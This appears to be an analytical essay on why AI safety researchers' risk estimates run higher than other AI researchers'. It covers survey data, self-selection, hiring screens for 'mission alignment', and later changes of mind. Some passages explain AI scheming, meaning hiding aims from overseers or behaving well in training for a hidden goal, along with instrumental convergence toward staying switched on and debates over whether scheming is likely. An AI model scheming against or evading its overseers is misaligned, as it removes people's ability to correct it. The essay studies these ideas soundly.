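*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports AI Impacts' 2023 survey, is still the main source of risk estimates from this wider group. AI Impacts does not appear to have released a later round. In its general question, AI Impacts asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", with no deadline. Among the 1,321 people who answered, the median estimate was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome that bad. In a separate group of 671, more than half thought that concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. Few who held this view are likely to have considered a career in AI safety.

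The 5% may be too high for AI researchers as a whole. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised how the survey framed its questions about extinction, and Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist who also criticised the survey, declined to take part. If many other sceptics declined too, the gap between safety researchers and their colleagues is wider than in the published figures.

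In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues also objected to treating researchers as forecasters. In the summer of 2024 they emailed 99,516 researchers who had published AI-related papers and asked, among other things, what one thing worried them most about AI. Of the 4,260 responses they analysed, 3,718 answered that question. Only 3.4% named existential risk and 4.0% named alignment and control. Adding the answers about disempowerment and advanced AI brings the total to about a tenth at most, roughly the same as for malicious use alone (10.6%). In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam adds that the share naming existential risk was about the same in universities and industry.

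The 3.4% is limited evidence of how likely respondents think extinction is. Someone who puts extinction at 10% might worry more about misinformation, which they consider certain, and someone who puts it at 1% might name extinction because nothing else would be as bad. The survey is also old for this subject. It took place before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering (Tech Brew, 2025).

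A person's biggest worry may affect whether they enter AI safety more than their risk estimate does, since people tend to choose careers around the problems they rank first. O'Donovan and colleagues identified about 165,000 authors in AI-related fields. If 3.4% of them worry most about existential risk, that is about 5,600 people, or nine times the estimated 600 technical safety researchers. Safety employers could fill every technical job from this group without rejecting anyone for having a low risk estimate.

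Experts who study AI's risks also disagree about which risk is most worrying. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each picked the three areas of risk, out of 24, that most concerned them over the five years to 2030. Only 26.8% picked the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* has the most recent estimates. In May and June 2026, the institute asked its panel of AI experts how likely it is that, by 2100, AI will directly cause a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity within five years. The experts gave separate answers for different rates of AI progress. Their median estimate is 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 10% if AI by then can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. In the latter case, their median estimate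 for a catastrophe on that scale from any cause is 15%.

The table compares these medians with safety leaders' February 2026 estimate of a 25% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100.

| Group and event | Median | Distance below 25%, in log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI authors, 2023: extinction or disempowerment from AI, no deadline | 5% | 1.8 |
| Expert panel, 2026: AI catastrophe by 2100, slow progress | 2% | 2.8 |
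| Expert panel, 2026: AI catastrophe by 2100, rapid progress | 10% | 1.1 |
| Expert panel, 2026: catastrophe from any cause by 2100, rapid progress | 15% | 0.6 |

None of the events matches the leaders' question exactly. The catastrophe in the panel's question could leave most of humanity alive, which makes it more likely than extinction, but it excludes a loss of control in which few people die. Even so, the panel's answers suggest that much of the gap depends on how fast people expect AI to improve. An expert who becomes convinced that progress will be fast might raise their estimate from 2% to 10% without changing any other belief, and would also gain a reason to start working on safety.

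### How much self-selection would be enough

The 2023 answers from AI researchers had a median of 5% and a mean of about 16%. If the log-odds of their estimates follow a bell curve, matching those figures requires a standard deviation of about 2.4. By this rough calculation, 38% of researchers would put the risk at 10% or more, which is at the low end of what AI Impacts found.

Suppose the chance of entering the safety field rises by the same factor with every unit of log-odds. A factor of only about 1.4 is enough to move the median from 5% to 25%. A researcher at 50% would then be 2.6 times as likely to enter the field as one at 5%. If all 600 technical safety researchers came from the 165,000 authors, about 3 in every 1,000 authors at 5% would have entered, compared with 7 in every 1,000 at 50%. That seems a small difference for a decision as large as choosing a career. Random error in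 the 2023 answers would raise the required factor, because people choose careers based on their beliefs, which the answers would then measure imperfectly. If half the variance were noise, a researcher at 50% would have to be between six and seven times as likely to enter as one at 5%, which is still plausible.

Self-selection might also work as a threshold. Perhaps people who think the danger is remote never consider the field, while for everyone above some level, the decision to join depends on their skills, savings and family, no matter how high their estimate is. The next table compares both versions with the answers from the February 2026 summit.

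| | AI researchers (fitted curve) | Gradual self-selection | Nobody below 5% enters | Summit answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median | 5% | 25% | 21% | 25% |
| Mean | 16% | 35% | 31% | 34% |
| Middle half | 1–21% | 6–63% | 10–45% | 14–50% |
| Share below 5% | 50% | 22% | 0% | 0% |
| Share at 50% or more | 11% | 32% | 22% | At least about 25% |

The gradual self-selection model matches the average estimate but predicts far too many low ones, with about 13 of the 59 leaders answering below 5%, when none did. The threshold model fits the spread much better. Lowering the threshold to 1% would give a median of 10%, the same as in the 2020 survey of safety and governance researchers.

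So the high average can be explained without a hiring filter. But the good fit isn't evidence that employers played no part, because data on staff can't separate self-selection from hiring. If every employer rejected applicants whose risk estimates were below 5%, the fourth column would be the same. The summit's invitations could have had a similar effect. Employers can't have applied such a threshold strictly in 2021, though, since at least two respondents that year put the risk from misaligned AI below 5%.

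### An audience at Harvard

A public lecture is a rare chance to observe self-selection with no employer involved. In March 2026, about 180 people went to a Harvard event on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. Soares gave a short talk, then answered questions from the audience and from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event.

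Before the talk, the audience's median estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was in the 40–60% band, and the mean was about 50%. These 89 people had only chosen to attend an evening lecture. Half of them worked outside universities, and another 13 were retired. In log-odds, their median was 2.9 units above that of the AI authors in 2023, a bigger gap than the one between those authors and the safety leaders.

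Some of the gap has other causes. Kestin and Soares told respondents to assume that companies would develop AI "largely unimpeded by external intervention", which probably raised the answers, and they offered seven bands instead of an open box. AI also advanced a great deal between 2023 and 2026. The audience came from the bookshop's mailing list, not from the population of AI authors, so it may have been more worried to begin with.

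A second question helps with that last problem because other pollsters had used the same wording. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The audience was thus more worried than both the general public and AI researchers, though again the earlier polls were two or three years old.

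A lecture with that title would attract convinced people more strongly than most job advertisements do. But a career is a much bigger commitment than an evening, and people who are only curious will rarely make it. If anything, how worried someone is probably affects their choice of career more than their decision to attend a lecture.

### Studying the arguments

Safety researchers know the arguments about AI risk better than other AI researchers do, and they are more worried. Studying the arguments may raise people's risk estimates, in which case people might enter the field with ordinary views and become pessimists through the work. Or people who are already worried may be more likely to study the arguments. Either explanation could be true even if employers don't prefer pessimists.

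For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field asked 111 AI experts, most of them academics, how well they knew four ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. Sixty-three per cent had never heard of it or had heard only the name. Those who knew it better were less likely to agree that people overstate the catastrophic risks of advanced AI, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that answer.

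The difference was larger for familiarity with scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Among people who knew the idea, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off" a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk may come from not knowing the research. But the survey measured knowledge and opinion at the same time, so the people who knew about oversight might equally have learned about it because they already doubted the off switch. The ten or so safety researchers in the sample also complicate the comparison, because they had both more knowledge of safety ideas and more concern than the other respondents. Most of them came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the study.

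Field's survey included an experiment that could in principle show cause and effect. Field randomly assigned each participant one of four short readings. Three warned about technology, including a passage by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and a dramatic near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a magazine article that did not mention extinction. Concern rose slightly after the readings, but the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. This is evidence against the idea that a few minutes with the arguments will alarm an expert. It is weak evidence about the effects of years of study, and experts who had already heard the arguments had less to learn from them.

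The Harvard results seem to point the other way. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates after the event and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. So arguments can raise newcomers' estimates, at least briefly. But everyone heard the same talk, so there was no comparison group, and some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker they had just heard.

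Before the event, people who knew the subject well gave no higher estimates than people who did not, which fits poorly with both explanations. But who chose to attend could have hidden a real link between knowledge and estimates. Someone who knows little about AI risk probably needs to be quite worried to go to such a lecture, whereas someone who knows a lot may attend out of professional interest. The newcomers who attended would then be more worried than most newcomers, which would shrink or erase the difference between the two groups at the lecture. The same could happen among job applicants.

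A third possibility is that an earlier belief leads people both to study the arguments and to worry about AI risk. The best candidate is the belief that AI will soon match or exceed human abilities. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 5% of respondents who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not.

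### Company researchers and academics

Interviews give more detail about how people end up in places where others share their views. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were academics. The interviews covered the automation of AI research and the possibility that each generation of AI systems would build a better one at an ever faster pace. Twenty of the 25 considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks.

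Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to that point, while academics more often expected major obstacles. The participants had several explanations for the divide:

- Company researchers had seen progress at first hand, and had watched earlier objections turn out to be wrong.
- Company leaders encouraged staff to discuss these scenarios. In universities, one participant said, raising them meant being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".
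- "Deep believers" often left academia to join the companies.
- Companies had investors to impress and so had an incentive to exaggerate what their systems could do.

Only the third of these is self-selection. The first is learning, and the others are social and financial pressure. All four could operate at once, and interviews done at one time can't show how much each contributed. Field and colleagues also found some participants through personal contacts and referrals, and deliberately looked for people who disagreed, so even the size of the divide is uncertain.

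The divide doesn't extend to industry in general. In the 2024 survey, O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in firms were more likely than those in universities to name hype as their main worry (7% against 4%) and to think the public worries too much about AI. Most firms that employ AI researchers are not trying to build superintelligence. If deep believers are leaving academia, they seem to be moving to a handful of companies, which also employ many of the field's safety researchers. A safety team at one of these companies could hire at random from the company's other staff and still be more worried than the typical published AI researcher.

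### Theologians who believe in God

Critics also compare safety researchers to theologians, who, like philosophers of religion, tend to choose their subject because they believe in God. This is a good objection to citing the field's average estimate as the verdict of experts, but it supports the employers' side in the dispute about hiring.

The comparison with theologians fits optimists less well. A theologian who gave God a 5% chance of existing would be unusual, but a safety researcher could put the risk from AI at 5% and have an ordinary reason for doing the work. About eight billion people are alive, so even a 2% chance that AI kills everyone amounts to an expected 160 million deaths. Someone who accepts that estimate and thinks research can reduce the risk can justify a career in the field.

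Many AI researchers combine modest risk estimates with support for safety work. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, whose median respondent put the risk at 5%, 70% thought safety research should have a higher priority. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), an earlier survey of machine learning researchers, reported 68%, up from 47% in a similar survey in 2016. Both surveys defined safety broadly, so some supporters may have been thinking of reliability rather than extinction. Field's survey asked specifically about catastrophic risks, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, while 43% agreed that people generally overstate them. At least a fifth must therefore have agreed with both.

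People can support the work without choosing to do it. If two people think their research would cut the risk by the same proportion, the one who puts the risk at 50% expects to do ten times as much good as the one who puts it at 5%. Other careers will look relatively more attractive to the optimist, even one who accepts the whole argument about stakes. In the calculation above, a ratio of 2.6 was enough to produce the field's high average. Pessimism can also discourage people, since someone at 98% may think research has little chance of helping, and this would leave fewer researchers at the very top of the range.

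The theologian objection applies less to people who became worried while doing other work. *Personal Statement on AI Risk* is by a researcher who has worked on AI for more than fifteen years, lately at OpenAI on reasoning methods and on training models with less data. The researcher had expected language models to become ordinary and harmless once people understood their limits, as earlier AI techniques had, but is now "extremely concerned" about future models. A desire to work on safety can't explain that career. However, one case is little evidence of how often researchers change their minds this way, and those who grow less worried have little reason to publish a statement about it.

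### Concern outside safety teams

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning of "a real risk" that AI development could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development. The statement had 1,134 signatories on the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and over 1,200 a day later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). That is more than the estimated 1,100 full-time equivalents in the whole safety field.

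Many of the signatories build AI systems for a living. The first names on the list include the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines, Anthropic's chief executive, and a few heads of safety teams. Concern about losing control of AI clearly extends beyond people who work on safety. In November 2026 Sandle drew a similar conclusion about AI researchers more widely from the survey in which over half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

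None of the signatories had to give a probability, and, as with the November survey, readers cannot infer one from a wish to be able to slow down. The signatories' published comments vary widely. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people must slow a "deadly race" to survive, while Laura Weidinger of Google was concerned that AI should serve the public interest. The signatories are also a self-selected minority, since Google and Meta alone employ tens of thousands of engineers. Some employees may have signed because several of their own executives had, and signing was easier than explaining why they hadn't.

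The statement still affects how one should judge safety teams inside these companies. If a team's median estimate is 25%, compared with 5% among AI authors, the gap suggests strong selection for worry. But if their colleagues in other departments were at 15%, much of that selection would have happened when people chose which company to join, before anyone applied to the safety team. A company could check by asking its safety staff and its other researchers the same question in the same week.

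## How safety employers choose staff

The best evidence of how employers treat applicants is what employers ask for and what applicants and interviewers remember, since the views of existing staff can't show this. No safety employer appears to ask for a risk estimate in its job adverts. Many ask for concern about catastrophic risk or for "mission alignment", and an applicant's estimate could affect how well they seem to meet either requirement.

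### What employers ask for in writing

Nine employers give a fair idea of the range of hiring practices. Google DeepMind published a long hiring post for its AGI safety and alignment team in 2026. OpenAI's adverts include *Researcher, Misalignment Research* and *Researcher, Alignment Science*, and its *Interview guide* describes its general approach. Anthropic has recruited for a four-month safety fellowship and for permanent research posts, and *Shape how AI meets the world* sets out its principles.

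Among smaller organisations, MIRI has advertised for a *Technical Governance Researcher*, and Redwood Research lists what it looks for on its careers page. METR has advertised for researchers and, some years ago, for a *Technical Recruiter*. Apollo Research, which studies scheming (AI systems hiding their aims from the people who oversee them), has advertised for a *Research Scientist/Engineer (Science of Scheming)*. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has advertised for a *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*. Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, sought technical safety grantmakers in late 2025.

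| What the employer wants | Employer and post | Decisive words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Concern about catastrophic risk | Google DeepMind, AGI safety | "potentially existential risks for humanity" |
| Concern about catastrophic risk | Anthropic, safety fellows | "motivated by reducing catastrophic risks" |
| Concern about catastrophic risk | MIRI, technical governance | "reducing existential risks from AI" |
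| Concern about catastrophic risk | Redwood Research, all posts | "a deep interest in AI safety" |
| Concern about catastrophic risk | OpenAI, misalignment | "thinking about these problems night and day" |
| Mission alignment | OpenAI, all posts | "alignment with our mission and values" |
| Mission alignment | Anthropic, all posts | "Put the mission first" |
| Mission alignment | METR, first interviews | "culture fit, and mission alignment" |
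| Independent views, with no set conclusion | Coefficient Giving, grantmakers | "well thought out views on the sources and severity" of risk |
| Independent views, with no set conclusion | Apollo Research, scheming | "deeply thought about the problem of AI scheming" |
| Independent views, with no set conclusion | UK AISI, model transparency | "poke holes in safety claims" |
| No view on catastrophic risk | OpenAI, alignment science | "trustworthy, honest, and reliable" AI |
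| No view on catastrophic risk | Anthropic, alignment science | "Care about the impacts of AI" |
| No view on catastrophic risk | METR, research | How projects fit "METR's overall mission" |

Anthropic, OpenAI and METR each appear in more than one group, so the requirement depends on the job as well as the employer. For frontier risk work, OpenAI looks for "enthusiasm for long-term AI safety", but for agent safety work it will consider people who have never worked on safety.

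Google DeepMind is the most explicit about beliefs. Its safety team says its members are "bought into" the ideas that AGI "might" come soon, that it is "potentially" a threat to humanity's existence, and that they have a responsibility to act. An applicant who puts the risk at 5% could accept this cautious wording, but LeCun could not. The team adds that its members disagree significantly about the details and the best plan. Selecting applicants on these beliefs would exclude people whose risk estimates are far below 10% but keep many optimists. It would also exclude someone who expects AGI in 2100, whatever their risk estimate, which might help explain why safety leaders agree more closely on timing than on risk.

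MIRI wants researchers willing to work towards its goals, which it sums up as the world needing to build an "Off Switch" for AI. People with very different risk estimates can support that policy. Someone who puts the risk at 8% might want an off switch as insurance, while someone who puts it at 95% might think the switch would come too late.

Coefficient Giving asks applicants for their views on how severe the risk is, without specifying what those views should be, and wants people who keep revising them in conversation. But in a later advert it describes as a core premise of its work that it is responsible if its funding could prevent a global catastrophe and doesn't. An applicant who thought the risk negligible would have little reason to think the job worth doing.

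UK AISI has asked for people who can "poke holes in safety claims". The team's work includes reviewing AI developers' arguments that their systems are safe, so the request mainly favours people who doubt reassurances. Pessimists about AI risk may do that at least as readily as optimists.

A written requirement shows that an employer cares about something, but rarely how much. The British civil service is a partial exception. In another advert, UK AISI explains that under Civil Service Commission rules its list contains all the selection criteria for the interview, so interviewers are not supposed to mark an applicant down for an opinion the list doesn't mention. The other employers don't promise this.

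### Networks and referees

Some employers start hiring before they advertise a job widely. When MIRI set out to add two to eight people to its communications team for 2026, it began with its "existing network", asked readers to tell their friends, and left its main push on sites like LinkedIn until January.

Personal contacts also matter after people apply. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that the strongest signal in hiring is having worked directly with the candidate or hearing a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague. Employers have too few senior people to supervise juniors, so a bad hire wastes scarce supervision time. Interviewees found ordinary academic references almost useless, because "every professor says their students are brilliant".

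*Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* reports that, for the summer 2026 MATS cohort, 19.6% of the 250 applicants with a referee at an AI safety organisation got onto at least one mentor's list of preferred candidates, compared with 7.2% of the rest. These 250 people were 11% of the applicants but 26% of those on a list. MATS also found that the number of kinds of safety activity in an applicant's background, such as courses and research programmes, predicted success barely better than chance. A reference from someone at a safety organisation seems to help an applicant more than a varied background in safety.

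Applicants with referees in the field may succeed more often partly because they are better at safety research, which they have often done already. Among applicants for empirical research who had reached the final stage, having such a referee only weakly predicted success.

Safety employers' preference for people they know disadvantages strangers, who are probably more optimistic on average, since AI researchers in general give much lower risk estimates than safety researchers do. Referrals could therefore raise the average estimate among staff even if no referee discussed p(doom) with the candidate. The preference doesn't directly disadvantage optimists, because a researcher with a p(doom) of 8% who has worked for a respected safety team has the same kind of reference as a colleague with a p(doom) of 80%.

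### Fellowships

Newcomers can find a referee through a fellowship, and many employers recruit from fellowships. Anthropic made full-time offers to more than 40% of the fellows in its earlier cohorts. Redwood Research directs people who want a fellowship to MATS and Astra. UK AISI counts training at a programme like MATS in a research scientist applicant's favour. People in one large group of MATS projects often go on to work at Anthropic, Redwood Research or OpenAI.

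MATS tells applicants that it wants people "genuinely committed" to alignment, security and responsible governance, not just to a career in AI. It also expects them to know the main models of AI risk before they apply. One way it checked this was by scoring applicants' rankings of AI risks against a reference ordering.

The unnamed analyst behind MATS's figures recommends keeping the ranking question as "a cheap and effective screen" and mentions a colleague's memo that argues for filtering more aggressively for commitment to safety. The question is probably the closest thing in the field's hiring to a documented filter on opinion, although it covers which risks matter most, not how likely they are.

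Employers that recruit from fellowships can unknowingly reproduce the fellowships' bias in selection. Suppose a fellowship admits optimists at half the rate of equally able pessimists, and an employer hires only former fellows, without regard to their views. The employer's records will show equal treatment, but its ratio of optimists to pessimists will be half what it would have been if the fellowship had admitted both at the same rate. Someone who studied only the employer's decisions would attribute the shortage of optimists to self-selection.

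### Forms, tests, interviews and offers

Newcomers are the applicants most likely to have to explain their beliefs on the application form. Google DeepMind's safety team encourages applicants to write one paragraph on why they would be a good fit and another on why they want to join. The team finds mission alignment hard to judge from a CV, so applicants who haven't worked on extreme risks need to explain why they want to change direction. A newcomer who puts the risk at 5% has to explain why they want to work on a danger they consider unlikely, and the reader has no other evidence of their commitment. Someone with the same estimate who has spent years on AI safety may never have to mention it.

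Work tests probably leave less room for opinion, at least when the task is technical. Apollo Research sets a take-home test of about two and a half hours. METR's *Careers* lists a coding screen, take-home tests and an in-person trial of about two days as possible stages. Opinions could matter more in Coefficient Giving's paid test, which takes six to eight hours, if it resembles the job, because grantmakers there decide which research to fund based partly on how likely they think different catastrophes are. A marker could mistake an unfamiliar estimate for poor judgement.

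Interviews give employers the most room to weigh a candidate's views. *Technical Recruiter* describes a METR employee who would assess mission alignment in first interviews and decide who went further, using criteria agreed with the hiring manager. *Anthropic’s Interview Process & Questions*, published by Interviewing.io, which coaches job candidates, and based on conversations with Anthropic engineers, warns that Anthropic tests mission alignment in the first recruiter call and that candidates can fail that call. A coaching company has an interest in making interviews sound difficult, but Anthropic holds a separate interview about culture, as its staff have confirmed.

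Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes Anthropic's job interviews. One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if Anthropic abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. Others remembered a more general question about trading revenue for safety. Candidates also have to describe a moral dilemma they have faced. Interviewers receive suggested questions but no full script, according to a former employee, so candidates may be asked different questions.

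A person's risk estimate could affect their answer to the question about shares, even though the question is about money and motives. Someone who thinks catastrophe is very unlikely may find it harder to welcome a large personal loss to prevent one. But they might reasonably assume that Anthropic would take such a drastic step only if the danger had become obvious, and then their present estimate would hardly matter.

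Hiring also depends on which applicants accept their offers. MIRI advertised its governance post at $120,000 to $200,000, and OpenAI advertised its misalignment post at $295,000 to $445,000 plus shares. An applicant who sees the work as a defence against a likely disaster has more reason to accept the lower salary than one who thinks disaster unlikely. If optimists turn down lower-paid offers more often, they will be scarce even at an employer that tried to hire them.

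### What "mission alignment" could mean

An interviewer who assesses mission alignment could be judging any of four qualities. We can compare them by asking how a researcher who puts the risk at 5% and sincerely wants to reduce it would do on each.

| Quality | Possible question | Likely result for this researcher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk estimate | How likely is a catastrophe? | Poor, if the interviewer prefers worried people |
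| Motivation | Why do you want this job? | Good, if they can explain why 5% is enough |
| Knowledge of the arguments | Why might an AI system scheme? | As good as their reading |
| Research agenda | Which problems would you work on? | Depends on the team's plans |

Only the first tests the estimate directly, but the others can still filter applicants by it if they correlate with it. For knowledge, the correlation may be weak. Suppose it is 0.23, as strong as the link Field found between knowing one safety idea and doubting that people overstate catastrophic risks. A preference for knowledge as strong as the earlier preference for mission alignment would then raise the middle estimate from the invented applicants' 12% to about 16%, compared with 23% for mission alignment. Apollo Research wants people who know all the relevant literature on scheming, and a critic who had read it and disagreed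 could still qualify.

Selecting staff by research agenda could even work against pessimists. Google DeepMind's safety team prefers producing knowledge to advocacy, and says it describes this approach mainly to select candidates who are enthusiastic about it. An optimist who enjoyed testing theories about future systems might fit in better there than a pessimist who wanted to campaign for a halt to AI development.

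### What applicants and employers report

An employer's admission that it prefers certain beliefs is more convincing than a claim that it welcomes all opinions, because almost any employer would like to be thought open-minded. OpenAI, for example, says in its *Interview guide* that it wants "diverse perspectives" but doesn't indicate whether these include different views on catastrophe. Google DeepMind says it wants people who take existential risk seriously. That might put off good applicants, and the team has no obvious reason to exaggerate it, so it is strong evidence that some beliefs count in hiring, though not that a 5% estimate would count against anyone.

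The hiring managers who spoke to MATS talked mostly about skills. They wanted people who could choose promising research questions and work without much supervision, and, for policy posts, people who knew how governments work. They also mentioned that mission alignment could help outsiders get considered for safety research at the leading AI companies. This is moderately good evidence that managers think of ability before opinion, but the interviews were about talent shortages, and few people would bring up their own biases in that setting. Managers can also prefer people who sound like them without realising it.

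Applicants' accounts are weaker evidence. One person wrote on Blind, an anonymous forum about workplaces, that they had told Anthropic they would not be happy if its shares fell to zero, and that the interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer". This is one applicant's impression of a question about money, so it supports the idea that Anthropic screens for motivation but is little evidence about risk estimates. First-hand accounts from people who believe they missed out on a safety job because of a low risk estimate seem to be rare, perhaps because this seldom happens or because such people keep quiet. The applicant who described the share question to Axios insisted on anonymity for fear of losing future opportunities.

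Rejected applicants who sincerely blame their views on AI risk would usually be guessing. Anthropic gives no feedback on interviews, and Coefficient Giving gives none in the early stages. Suppose a programme makes offers to 6% of applicants, but a filter against optimists halves their chances to 3%. Of 100 optimists, 97 would be rejected, and only three of those would have received offers without the filter. If all 97 blamed their views, 94 would be wrong, even though the filter had halved their chances. A hiring panel member who had seen colleagues reject a strong candidate over a low risk estimate would be a much more reliable source.

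The best counterevidence is that some optimists and doubters have safety jobs. Rohin Shah sees no compelling argument that AI will end up with catastrophic goals by default, yet he leads the Google DeepMind team that wants its members "bought into" existential risk. That requirement can't be meant to exclude everyone with his doubts. His case and the low estimates that eight researchers gave in 2021 are strong evidence that several employers have no absolute bar against such views.

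Shah's interview is weak evidence of how often optimists get hired, because he was already running the team when he expressed these doubts. A senior researcher can safely express opinions that an unknown applicant might hide. A more informative case would be a junior researcher who had publicly criticised the main arguments for catastrophe and then got a job through an ordinary application. Even then, unusual talent might have outweighed the interviewer's dislike of their views.

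### The case for screening on motivation, and its costs

Employers have good reasons to ask why someone wants a safety job. Safety posts at AI companies now pay extremely well, and according to Axios, some of Anthropic's candidates spend thousands of dollars on coaching. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has reportedly questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons. An employee who mainly wants the salary may keep quiet about a safety concern that threatens revenue. MATS, a charity-funded programme whose only goal is to reduce catastrophic risks, gets little for its money if a fellow uses the training to build more powerful AI.

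Shared aims also make a team easier to run. Google DeepMind's safety team believes it gets a lot done because its members are "on the same page", and that sharing a mission helps them coordinate. When senior researchers have little time to supervise, having to persuade a new colleague that the work matters is a real burden.

None of these reasons requires a high risk estimate, since someone who puts the risk at 5% can be just as willing to give up money for the work as someone who puts it at 50%. The strongest objection to screening on motivation is that interviewers may treat a low estimate as a sign of weak commitment. Over many hires, this would leave a team with fewer people inclined to question its assumptions.

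Hiring people who share a team's preference could affect the quality of its work, because they are less likely to notice when that preference has become a mistake. Google DeepMind's safety team, for example, is looking for people who are enthusiastic about its focus on future systems, though it acknowledges that this focus has probably made it late to useful research on present ones. The team may be right that the benefits of the focus outweigh this drawback.

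The stakes of hiring are higher at a funder. In late 2025 Coefficient Giving's technical safety team had three grantmakers and expected to give out more than $130 million that year. The team relies heavily on their personal judgement, often about entire research agendas. If all three had similar views on where the danger lies, researchers at many other organisations could struggle to get money for work that assumes something different.

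Screening also rewards people who know what interviewers want to hear. When coaching companies warn candidates that Anthropic tests mission alignment from the first call, applicants who care mostly about money can prepare a suitable answer. The Blind user who admitted to caring about the share price may have been more honest than some applicants who passed. Past choices, such as turning down better-paid work, are harder to fake, but people without savings have had fewer chances to make them.

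Employers could check whether mission alignment predicts good work rather than assume it does, because selection criteria can stay in use for years without being useful. Across three cohorts, MATS found that a coding test predicted who got into the programme but not how well mentors later rated them. A link between test scores and ratings may be hard to detect among fellows who mostly did well on the test. Mentors had not yet rated the summer 2026 fellows when MATS analysed their applications in May. Once they have, comparing the ratings with the fellows' risk-ranking scores would show whether agreement with the reference ordering goes with better research, or only with getting in.

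## Changes of mind and departures after hiring

An employer could hire equal numbers of optimists and pessimists, treat them identically, and still have a lopsided staff a few years later, because some people revise their estimates once they are doing the work and others leave. No safety employer appears to have published its staff's estimates at hiring alongside their later ones. The evidence is limited to one question in an old survey, some remarks by insiders, and the public statements of people who changed their minds or resigned.

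### A scenario that lost support

In the August 2020 survey of prominent safety and governance researchers, 69% of respondents said they had lowered their probability for the "Superintelligence" scenario since their first year in the field. That is about 52 people if all 75 respondents answered the question. In this scenario, a single hostile AI system quickly becomes able to dominate the world. The survey result is the only figure for how a large group of these researchers changed their minds.

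The survey team warned against reading this as evidence that the work makes people calmer. Respondents might have come to think that some other catastrophe would happen first, while still finding a sudden takeover just as plausible as before. The team also noted that almost all the other scenarios had become prominent only in the previous four years or so. Someone who entered the field in 2014, when there was one well-known scenario for an AI disaster, had at least five to consider by 2020.

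Suppose a researcher first put the overall risk at 20% and attributed four-fifths of it to the Superintelligence scenario, giving that scenario a probability of 16%. Six years later, the researcher puts the overall risk at 40% but attributes only a fifth of it to that scenario, or 8%. This person belongs with the 69% because the scenario's probability has halved, even though their overall risk estimate has doubled.

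The figure also depends on people's memories of their earlier views, and it leaves out anyone who had quit the field by 2020. It is still good evidence that opinions change after people enter the field. Most of these researchers remembered starting with a different view of the best-known scenario, so an interviewer who had asked about it then would have heard that earlier view.

### Alex Turner in 2024 and 2026

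Alex Turner, who writes online as TurnTrout, worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind and had earlier proved theorems about AI systems that seek power. By 2024 he thought he had "misdirected thousands of hours" on those proofs. That year he posted an essay, *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, that criticized several of the field's standard reasons for expecting a catastrophe. He wrote, "I undid those updates and am now more optimistic."

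Turner's main target was the counting argument for scheming. A scheming AI behaves well in training only because doing so serves some hidden aim, and almost any aim would do. An AI that behaves well for honest reasons needs a fairly specific set of goals. Proponents infer that there are more possible schemers than honest systems, so training will probably produce a schemer. Turner replied, drawing on a draft by other critics, that by the same reasoning neural networks would never learn anything general. Of the functions that fit a set of training examples, vastly more fail on new examples than succeed. Yet a network trained on 992 four-digit addition problems did learn to solve new ones. Turner concluded that the counting argument provides roughly no evidence, and that without it the probability of scheming "plummets".

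Turner did not claim that alignment is easy, and he still worried about misuse by states, competitive pressure to automate decisions, and people turning models into agents and giving them large projects. His argument excluded AI that developers deliberately train to be agentic, meaning able to pursue goals by itself. When a commenter asked about such a case, a powerful system trained at length to achieve outcomes in many environments, he answered that it "could be a very bad idea", though he did not think it obviously led to doom.

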